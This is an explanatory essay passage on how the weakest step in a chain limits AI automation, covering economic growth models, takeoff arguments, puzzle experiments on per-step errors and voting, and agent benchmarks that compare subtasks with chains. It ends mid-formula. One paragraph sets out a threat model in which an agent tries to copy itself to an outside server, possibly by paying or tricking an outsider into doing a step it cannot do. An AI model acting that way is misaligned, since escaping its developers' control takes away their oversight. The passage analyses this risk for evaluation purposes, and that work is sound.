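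Gans and Goldfarb's model has no task order, but much real work does, and the order affects how often a person has to check the AI's output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must complete a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI run several steps in a row, called an AI chain, while a person checks only the last step. If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

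In their main example, a person needs 25 minutes for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. (The minutes are illustrative because the source gives no unit of time.) AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work on each step alone takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If the firm chooses the faster option for each step separately, a person does the first two and AI does the third, for an average total of 35.4 minutes. If AI runs all three, it succeeds in only 26% of its attempts, but each attempt takes a person four minutes to check, so the job takes 15.6 minutes on average. The firm should therefore give AI all three steps, including the second, which it fails 70% of the time.

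This shows how a firm can work around a weak step without a better model, but it depends on the same conditions as the retries discussed earlier. Demirer and colleagues assume that every attempt is independent, that the person's check catches every failure, and that the AI's own time is free. If AI always succeeded at the second step in three out of ten versions of the job and always failed in the other seven, retrying would go on forever in those seven. Even with independent attempts, if AI got a step right only one time in twenty, the chain would take 94 minutes of the person's time. The firm would then give that step back to a person, along with the first step, even though AI does the first step almost perfectly.

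A single step that AI does badly can therefore keep people doing the steps next to it. Demirer and colleagues show this with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the arrangements that take the least human time all leave AI out, and people do all the work in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are adjacent, AI runs them as a chain and human time drops to about 24 minutes. AI's average ability over the four steps is the same in both cases.

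They also model a job with one easy step and one that is eleven times as difficult for AI, raising a single measure of AI quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and human time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above that, AI does both steps, and human time falls to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1. Human time never jumps, but a small improvement in AI saves nearly thirty times as much of it just above the second threshold as just below. Somebody who extended the trend from the middle range would therefore badly underestimate the later drop.

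Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on American occupations and in business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. They combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Anthropic's models for. The steps AI carries out tend to sit next to each other, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also does. Where the steps AI can do are scattered, it does fewer of them. These patterns fit the model, although the researchers used a language model to put the occupations' tasks in order. They didn't test whether gains accelerate at a threshold, which would require following the same workflows as AI improves.

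### Weak links across an economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link formula to the whole economy. If the tasks that machines make unlimited now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3 and put cognitive work at a third of GDP. With those values, an unlimited supply of all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labor when that labor is half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2. The post is by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject. None of these calculations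 includes what the replaced workers would go on to produce.

Jones and Tonetti defend a low σ with studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Many of these studies estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits on σ. They also cite computing's share of business income, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about fifty million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

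Forecasts also need an estimate of how quickly tasks pass from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, private business had automated 33% of its tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. They then estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks, and that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later productivity growth. They call the ChatGPT step "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap in yearly improvement between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

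They simulate two futures. If AI follows the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If every industry comes to resemble computer manufacturing, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. In a later version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

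Each simulation has variants in which people keep 3% of tasks forever, machines eventually take all of them, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the slower future, the variants grow at indistinguishable rates for 75 years, although they end in stagnation, explosion and something in between. In this model, economic statistics would not show for decades whether the last tasks can be automated.

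Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas firms would aim their research at whatever was holding up production. The weak-link formula supports this objection. With twenty equal tasks at σ = 0.5, each earns 5% of income at the start, so improving one by 1% raises output by about 0.05%. Once nineteen are unlimited, the last earns all the income, and improving it by 1% raises output by about 1%. Mollick made the same argument about AI companies and their weakest abilities. The argument implies that the last stretch would be shorter than the historical pace of automation suggests.

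Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep calming dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for decades. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, the blogger expects σ to matter little, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive.

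### Does the last task bring a jump?

At σ = 0.5, automating half of the twenty tasks doubles output. Automating the next nine multiplies it by ten, and automating the twentieth removes the limit on output. On this reasoning, most of the progress in AI should barely affect the economy, which should then change enormously when the last human task is automated. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a version of this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* and rejected it. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden jumps in past technologies, discusses the related idea that AI slightly better than people could be worth far more than AI slightly worse than people.

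Christiano answered that the first machines to do a whole process alone will do it badly. He argued that people will stay involved as long as they add something, so they will be adding little by the time they leave. For example, suppose machines do a thousand units of each of nineteen tasks, and people do one unit of the twentieth. With σ = 0.5, total output is 0.98. Replacing the people with a machine that only matches them leaves output unchanged. If the machine's output on the twentieth task then grows tenfold a year, total output reaches 8.4 after one year and 34 after two. It levels off near 53 because the other nineteen tasks now limit it.

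In these models, automating the last task makes output grow much faster but doesn't make it jump. Jones and Tonetti show this more generally. Firms hand a task to machines when machines become as cheap as people, so they gain nothing at the moment of switching. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do. Their proof assumes that machine ability at each task improves smoothly, which may not hold for a gating step. METR saw the success rate on one task go from 0% to 100% between two successive Claude models. If an agent goes from failing a step to doing it at a hundredth of the human cost within one release, firms never pass through the point of equal cost, and the gain arrives all at once.

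People will do the hard step until a model can. Suppose that each step takes a person an hour in the blocked task described earlier, where the agent is 99% reliable on nineteen steps and 5% reliable on one. If a person does the hard step without error and the agent does the rest, 83% of jobs succeed and each takes one human hour instead of twenty. Output per human hour rises more than sixteenfold, even though the agent alone still finishes only 4% of its attempts. When a later model gets the hard step right 90% of the time, the agent finishes 74% of jobs alone, which saves one more hour per job.

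Nearly all the hours saved came before full automation. But automating the last step may do more than automating all the others to raise the number of jobs that can get done, because the number of people who can do that step no longer sets a limit. The size of the gain depends on demand. A firm with a hundred such jobs a month saves only a hundred hours by automating the last step, while a firm with orders for ten thousand and only a few people able to do that step can fill many more of them.

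While staff fill the gap, a manager can see which step they still do and how long it takes them. That is better information about the gating step than an end-to-end score of 4%.

### When nobody can fill the gap

Christiano's reply works best when a person can do the missing step briefly, at a known moment, and then leave. A truck on the highway may need human help for only a few minutes in a ten-hour trip, but nobody knows in advance which minutes. The driver has to sit in the cab all day, so a system that drives 99% of the distance saves hardly any human time until it can do without the driver. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles, and contrasts radiologists, who keep many tasks, with Uber drivers, who could lose all of theirs. Aurora and Kodiak, two American companies, run trucks on restricted routes,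 which avoids some of the difficult situations.

Handing work over also takes time. In the long-run version of their model, Demirer and colleagues include a cost to the firm each time work passes from one worker to another, because somebody must explain what has happened so far. They note that a finished design is easier to hand over than half-finished work. The same should apply when an agent hands a task to a person. If the hard step falls in the middle of a long piece of software work, an engineer may need an hour to understand the agent's changes before doing a ten-minute step. Human help then saves little, and more of the gain comes only once the agent can do the step alone.

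The reply is weakest when the agent has to act without human help. If an agent tried to copy itself to an outside server, nobody at the AI company would do the step it couldn't do. Unless it could pay or trick an outsider into doing that step, completing nineteen of twenty steps would gain it nothing, and there would be no period of partial success in which people could see the danger growing. The same skills may still be visible in the agent's other work. An agent that can set up servers, move files and manage passwords will do this for paying customers first, just as models in Anthropic's Project Fetch helped people before they worked alone. Evaluators would know that the agent had most of the skills it needed, but not how soon it would acquire the last one.

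### Why harm may come sooner than the benefits

Jones, in the essay that shares its title with the talk, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. In the weak-link formula with twenty equal tasks and σ = 0.5, making one task unlimited raises output by 5%, while cutting one to a tenth of its level lowers output by 31% and stopping it altogether lowers output to zero. Jones's example is a person hacking the financial system or a virology lab with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering but needs no skill at banking or biology.

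An attack is also a chain of steps, however, and a missing skill can block it as easily as it blocks office work, as Morris and colleagues argued about biological attacks. Jones's attacker gets past this obstacle because a person can choose the target and do whatever the AI cannot. With that help, a criminal, like a company, can profit from an agent that never finishes a job alone, so this kind of misuse can begin well before agents can carry out an attack by themselves. A criminal who needs only one success can also tolerate an agent that usually fails, provided that the failures don't lead to arrest, whereas a company that wants to replace its staff needs the agent to succeed almost every time.

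## Puzzle experiments that locate the hard steps

The formulas so far assume we know how reliable each step is. That reliability is hard to measure in office work, because a step can have several right answers and people disagree about where a failed run went wrong. Puzzles with known solutions avoid both problems. A program can check every move, and researchers can start a model at any position in a puzzle and ask for the next move as often as they like.

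*LEAD*, by Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé, uses two such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for twelve disks. Checkers Jumping is played on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colors must swap places. Pieces only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one piece of the other color into it. That takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for twelve pieces a side. If every move carried the same small risk of error, twelve-disk Hanoi would be far harder, since it is 24 times as long.

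The prompt explains the best strategy, so the model only has to carry it out, without tools. Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of running it. In the first, the model writes the whole solution in one response. In the second, it makes as many moves as it can, then continues in a fresh call from the position it reached. In the third, called atomic decomposition, each call covers one move. The model sees only the rules, the strategy and the current position, and returns a move and the resulting position.

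Atomic decomposition generally did best, and it makes per-step reliability easy to measure. The researchers put the model at the correct position before each step and asked for that step 25 times in Hanoi and 50 times in Checkers Jumping.

### Where the errors fall

OpenAI's o4-mini got no step in Hanoi wrong more than 8% of the time with up to twelve disks. In Checkers Jumping, errors were concentrated on a few moves. Hard steps, which failed more than half the time, appeared at twelve pieces a side for o4-mini and at fifteen for the later GPT-5.2.

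The models usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. With thirteen pieces a side, o4-mini tended to leave one red piece out of a long run of red pieces, which made its board a cell too short, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini choose moves and write positions separately, with 32 votes on each step, doing both was about as accurate as writing the position alone. The hard step was copying out a row of identical letters, although a person looking for it would probably have studied the jumps.

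The errors also repeated. In fifty attempts at one of its hardest steps, o4-mini gave only two different answers, one 33 times and the other 17 times, and both contained the right move.

### Voting through a million moves

Voting removes errors that are rare and unrelated, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. According to the paper, leading reasoning models had managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers, and called it separately for each move.

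For every move, MAKER draws answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p on each draw and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with this probability:

P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong answer on a given move falls to about one in a billion, and the million-move run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At this error rate, a lead of two gives a better than 95% chance of completing a thousand moves.

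MAKER also discards suspicious responses before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once a response exceeded roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the system rejected responses longer than 750 tokens. It also rejected any response in the wrong format. One format check required the new position to contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. Without these filters, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

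Even in this easy puzzle, where most moves needed three votes, move 10,241 needed eighteen. One peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In many attempts, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the stack, which the rules forbid. The wrong votes split between two versions of the resulting position, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

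Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps had such high error rates, and they warn that a single such step can make a long task fail. They had earlier run GPT-4.1 mini twice on ten thousand randomly chosen steps to look for repeated errors, and no step failed both times. But that sample covers about 1% of a million moves, so it would miss a single bad step 99% of the time.

The theoretical paper *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the limit of voting in general terms. Samples from one model sometimes fail together, and no number of votes can push the error rate below the share of cases in which they do. For a 95% chance of finishing a million moves, the average chance of a shared failure must be below about one in twenty million per move.

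### Why votes fail in Checkers Jumping

Extra votes hurt at a hard step, as they did in the blocked task. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of ten votes instead of three lowers the right answer's chance of winning from 23% to less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé tried the lead-of-three rule on Checkers Jumping and then designed a procedure that works around the hard steps. At each position, the model first makes as many separate predictions of the next move and position as there are pieces on a side. If they all agree, the procedure accepts the answer and moves on, so the easy steps take little compute.

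If any prediction differs, the procedure treats the step as potentially hard and asks the model to write out the next eight moves in one response. Some responses start from the current position and others from one move earlier. If a response that starts one move earlier doesn't reproduce the move already made, the procedure discards it and draws another. Each remaining response counts as one vote for the current move and the position that follows it. The procedure keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by three.

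The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Pieces per side | One call per move | One call per move, with voting | Look-ahead procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
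| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle with sixteen pieces a side 96% of the time, but it never solved the 255-move puzzle with fifteen. All the odd sizes were harder than the even ones. If every move had the same chance of error, the longer puzzle would not be easier. Success instead depends on whether a particular size contains a position that the model writes down incorrectly.

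GPT-5.2's success rate with fifteen pieces rose from 0% to 100% when the researchers changed only how they called the model, though this took more tokens. With thirteen pieces, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per solution with voting and 7 million with the look-ahead procedure. With seventeen pieces, GPT-5.2 used 2 million with voting and 43.5 million with look-ahead.

A simpler remedy might work as well. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that filters like MAKER's would catch systematic errors, because a model can be confident in a wrong position. But the typical mistakes they list change the number of pieces on the board, and a program that counted the pieces would reject them, just as MAKER's format check rejected answers with missing disks. If the model got a step right one time in three and all its wrong answers had a missing piece, it would need about three calls to complete that step. So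 a simple check can still catch a systematic error that voting can't correct, provided somebody knows what to check for.

### Hard for one model, and from one starting point

The hard steps differ from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé measured how each of four models' errors were spread over the 195 moves of the puzzle with thirteen pieces a side. They compared the spreads using total variation distance, which is the share of one model's errors that would have to move to other steps to match the other model's spread. The distance between any two models was clearly greater than the distance between two batches of runs by the same model. A list of o4-mini's hard steps would therefore predict the errors in its own next attempt quite well but be a poor guide to GPT-5.2's hard steps, although OpenAI made both models.

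This suggests that a second model could check the first, but the finding may not apply to other kinds of error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen had the right answer. Models that learned from similar texts may share false beliefs about the law but still make different copying mistakes.

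A step's difficulty also depends on where the model's response starts. GPT-5.2's hardest move with fifteen pieces a side was move 63. The model got that move right half the time when its response began there, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. GPT-5.2 tends to get later moves right once it has got the first one right, which is why the look-ahead procedure requires a response to reproduce the move already made.

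An evaluator who starts an agent at the suspected blocking step can therefore underestimate how reliably the agent would complete that step during the full task. On move 63, GPT-5.2 would succeed 50% of the time if it started there, but almost always if it had just made the two preceding moves in the same response.

### Errors that samples agree on

The first stage of the look-ahead procedure treats disagreement among a model's samples as a warning. This works well for most steps that the model usually gets wrong. If its mistakes are all identical, seventeen samples will agree on the wrong answer only about once in 430 tries at a step it gets wrong 70% of the time. But they will do so 42% of the time at a step it gets wrong 95% of the time, and 84% of the time at one it gets wrong 99% of the time. The warning is therefore least likely to appear at the steps that most often block the task.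 Pushkin and Abbé found this false consensus with GPT-5.2 at seventeen pieces a side and Qwen3 at sixteen, where their procedure was also less successful.

Confident errors also recur outside puzzles. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), many people separately ran the same models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every person who ran it. Part of this agreement came from the order of the answer options, because accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them. A few questions also seem to have had ambiguous or incorrect answer keys.

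Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning changes a model's errors. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of questions, eight times per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one.

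Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions they got right in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting recovered about the same fraction of the remaining errors with or without reasoning on the main set of problems.

If better models generally behave like this, their failures will become fewer and more systematic, and will fit the weakest-link model more closely. Althoubi's comparison supports only part of that, because switching on reasoning differs from training a new generation of models, and many of the ten comparisons were too noisy to be convincing alone. Althoubi also reports work by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and examined the cases where every sample gave the same wrong answer. A standard detector based on disagreement did slightly worse than chance on those cases.

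### Tests beyond the two puzzles

Scores for whole solutions cannot show which steps are hard. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers interpret an abrupt collapse as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. But in Hanoi, a constant risk of error on each move is enough to produce such a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that is 99% reliable on every move would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time.

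In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) followed the errors step by step in a task that uses tools. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, which turns any text into a 32-character code through 64 rounds of arithmetic. The correct sequence is 196 tool calls, and the agent had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. In the main setup, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right, but another 71 sessions, some of them abandoned development runs, produced none.

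The failures were of both kinds. When a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of exact tools, it made occasional errors, and a vote among three samples removed almost all of them. But in seven long runs, the agent jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping the second half of one of MD5's four sections. None of the successful runs had this gap. The error is systematic in that it occurs at a fixed place, but it does not block the task, since many runs got past that point.

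The harness, the software that runs the model, caused the most complete block. When it dropped the model's earlier reasoning from memory between turns, the same model on the same input usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps. Pasting that reasoning into the visible part of the conversation did not help, but restoring it to its proper place let the agent carry its numbers through all 196 calls.

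Puzzle steps are also uniform, and a task can contain a weakness that appears only late. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a small Qwen3 model had to do a little processing at each step, keep a counter, and notice whether a code had appeared before. It made no counter errors in two sets of 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the local processing stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% throughout the first set. Errors in recognizing repeated codes became about nine times as frequent after step 200 in one set and twelve times as frequent in the other. In the first set, the model wrongly reported a new code as familiar once in 3,860 chances before step 200, and 39 times in 3,740 afterward. Testing all three skills over only the first hundred steps would not have revealed which one later failed most.

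Puzzles omit some things that make real tasks difficult. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping are hard partly because the models had no tools. *LEAD* cites earlier work in which models that failed such puzzles could write a short program that prints the entire solution, so an agent that could run code would get past these steps without getting any better at copying. The study also covers only four models, all since replaced by newer ones.

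The puzzle experiments also supply the plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which produces the plan. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents choose how to split up multiplication problems and vote on each split. The system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones. But a program can check the answer to a multiplication problem. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, there was no correct design to compare theirs with, and a vote among samples would have shown only which design a model proposed most often.

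## Benchmarks that compare single subtasks with chains

Unlike puzzles, office and software tasks rarely have a known right answer at every step, but researchers can still test the product model on whole subtasks. They give an agent each subtask alone, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with how often the agent completes all the subtasks in a row. If an agent succeeds at each of two subtasks 90% of the time, the product model predicts that it will complete both 81% of the time.

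The measured rate can differ from 81% for two reasons. The agent may tend to fail at both subtasks in the same runs, or the second subtask may be harder after the first than it is alone. The agent would complete both subtasks 90% of the time if the failures always coincided and 80% of the time if they never did. This range widens quickly as the chain gets longer. For twenty subtasks with a 93% success rate each, the product is 23%, but the agent could finish the chain anywhere from 0% to 93% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap.

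### Chains of up to twenty subtasks

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared single subtasks with chains for 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. Their benchmark has 13 "worlds", each a simulated online service with a series of up to twenty subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data transfer has failed because an access token expired. The agent has to use a hint in the error message to get a new token, then fetch the current reading and report its value and reference number.

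The benchmark contains 241 subtasks to do alone and 226 chains. A chain starts at the beginning of a world and ends at a particular subtask, so the longest covers all twenty subtasks. The generator built each subtask on the state left by a successful run of the previous one, so later subtasks can depend on identifiers from earlier ones. It kept a subtask only if a fairly weak model solved it in at least three of ten attempts.

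An agent has to satisfy two checks to pass. The state check looks for a planted value that only the correct calls return, and traces it to the response it should have come from. The other check compares each field of the agent's final answer, submitted as a form called an answer card, with the correct answer.

Each model made five attempts at every task. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the twenty-subtask chains in nine worlds. The 74% excludes two other worlds whose twenty-subtask chains no model ever passed. Wan and colleagues predicted the success rate on the chains by multiplying each model's success rates on the separate subtasks of each world. This gave an average of 41% for the twenty-subtask chains. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and measured rates were both 84%.

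They had a good reason to multiply success rates within each world before averaging. An agent that gets 99% of subtasks right in one world and 87% in another averages 93%. It would finish twenty subtasks in a row 82% of the time in the easier world and 6% in the harder one, for an average of 44%. Raising the 93% average to the twentieth power gives 23%, which would have made the gap look larger than it is.

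### Why the chains beat the prediction

Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues point out that a chain's grade depends only on the last subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks need, so the agent does not have to get every intermediate result right. The instruction for a chain also describes only one overall goal. Successful runs on the twenty-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so multiplying twenty success rates probably includes subtasks that the agent never had to do. Four subtasks at 93% each would be enough to produce roughly the measured 74%.

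Their other explanation is that success is correlated within a run, because a model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest. The pass rates alone aren't enough to separate this from the effect of the grading. The 33-point gap is therefore good evidence that these chains don't behave like twenty independent steps, but weak evidence about how agents would do if all twenty steps counted.

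### Two worlds with nearly all the failures

The models failed 219 of 855 runs in the nine worlds. In 169 of them (77%), the agent passed every state check and failed only the answer card, because it reported a wrong value, left out a field or never submitted the card. Two worlds account for 167 of these 169 failures. The models passed 4 of 95 runs in one of these worlds and 17 of 95 in the other.

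In the remaining seven worlds, the models passed 615 of 665 runs (92%), almost the same as their success rate on a single subtask. The other two worlds accounted for nearly all of the drop from 93% to 74%.

The failures cluster at one stage of two worlds, and the agents do nearly everything else reliably, as the weakest-link model predicts. If small independent risks were adding up, some runs should fail in every world, at many different stages. It is less certain that a single step causes the failures, because an agent can report a wrong value either by miscopying the right one or by misunderstanding early on which value the task required.

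Models from many companies also got stuck in the two worlds, whereas the hard moves in the Checkers Jumping puzzle differed from model to model. The models might share a weakness in reporting results, or the instructions in those two worlds might not make clear what the answer card should contain. Wan and colleagues have published all 44,362 transcripts, so other researchers could check these explanations.

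Repeated attempts also point to failures tied to particular tasks. When Wan and colleagues required all five attempts at a task to succeed, the strongest models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points. If a model had an independent 88% chance of passing each attempt, it would pass all five only 53% of the time, so the strongest models must fail the same tasks nearly every time. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, dropped from 68.5% to 42.2%, so more of its failures were random.

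The scores on chains of ten subtasks show the same thing. Nine models from seven companies each passed 45 of 60 runs, and no model passed more. A model would get this score if it always passed nine of the twelve worlds and always failed the other three.

### Chains that no model passes

If every model fails a chain, the chain could contain a gating step that none of them can do, or the test could be faulty. Wan and colleagues therefore looked for chains that none of the 19 models had passed in any of their five attempts. They found 18 among the 226, all but one in two worlds. Including these 18 chains lowers the average on twenty-subtask chains from 74% to 61%.

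In each of the 18 chains, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instruction does not mention. The benchmark's stored solution does those steps and passes, so the chains can be solved. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the missing information or because the chains are too hard for them. Their earlier quality checks could not have caught the problem, because a model tried each subtask separately, with that subtask's own instructions, and never a whole chain.

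In one of the two worlds, no run passed the chain of ten subtasks or any chain of twelve to twenty, but at least one run passed the chain of eleven, which suggests that the grading matters. If the tenth subtask were impossible for every model, every run should have failed the chain of eleven too, unless its grader didn't check that subtask. Adding the missing requirements to the instructions and rerunning the models would test this directly.

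Ninety-five failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because attempts by one model resemble each other and many of the models are related. Wan and colleagues calculate that zero passes among 19 models is compatible with up to 15% of such models passing the chain at least once in five tries. If the 19 count as only seven independent families, the figure rises to 35%. A cutoff of exactly zero passes also missed at least one chain with the same kind of fault, because one of its 95 runs passed.

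The agents rarely noticed anything wrong. They could ask for clarification or report that they were blocked, but they did so in only 8 of 1,710 runs on these chains. In nearly all the others, they submitted a wrong answer. Instructions that omit a requirement could also distort tests of dangerous abilities. If every model scores zero because of the omission, the result looks just as reassuring as if the models lacked a necessary skill.

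### Chains that do worse than the product

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report a departure in the opposite direction. They tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, grouped by how long each would take a person. The models passed 76% of the tasks that take up to five minutes and 52% of those that take two hours or more.

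To predict the effect of length, Khanal and colleagues treated a medium task (5 to 30 minutes) as two short ones and a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four. Qwen3 30B passed 76% of short tasks, so it was predicted to pass 33% of long ones, but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo was predicted to pass 29% of medium tasks but passed 12%.

These two examples are not typical of the study. By the same rule, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, was predicted to pass 30% of the long tasks but passed 63%.

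The comparison also doesn't truly test chaining, because the long tasks are not made up of the short ones. For example, one short programming task is to fix an off-by-one error, while one long task is to add login and access tokens to a web application. A long task can include a kind of step that no short task has, in which case multiplying the short-task success rates will overestimate the success rate on the long task. Human time is also only a rough guide to a task's length. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25.

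*APIFlow-Bench* avoids this problem by building chains from its own subtasks. A test in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) also does this, combining familiar parts of web pages into larger tasks. When the number of components rose from three to eight, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 97% to 46% and Qwen3-8B's fell from 85% to 19%. If the chance of failing each component had stayed the same, the two models would have succeeded 92% and 65% of the time with eight. The paper's method, which learns simple environments at test time, raised the scores at eight components to 88% and 61%, close to those predictions. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from combining the components rather than from any one of them.

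One subtask can make the next one harder. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a simulated robot had to walk through a door and then go to an object. The product of its success rates on the separate tasks was 89%, but it completed the chain only 71% of the time. It got through the door in 85% of runs, and in 83% of those it went on to reach the object. Sometimes it came out of the door facing the wrong way, with the object out of view. The product formula gives the right result (85% × 83% ≈ 71%) only with the success rates measured within the chain.

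A later subtask can also need information that the agent saw only once. In the hospital simulation *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), a card in the first picture shows which forceps the surgeon is keeping. The agent has to take the other pair in the next subtask, when the picture is no longer in its memory. Of six runs that got that far, three failed, two of them by taking the pair on the card. An agent given only that subtask, with instructions that named the right pair, would not make that mistake. The researchers plan to run each subtask alone for comparison but have not yet done so.

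### What correlated errors do

Khanal and colleagues attribute the worse-than-predicted results to correlated errors. An agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick with it, so one mistake leads to another. In an appendix, they derive from this that chains should succeed less often than the product predicts. If the reliability of each step stays fixed, however, positive correlation has the opposite effect. For two steps,

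P(both right) = p₁ × p₂ + c

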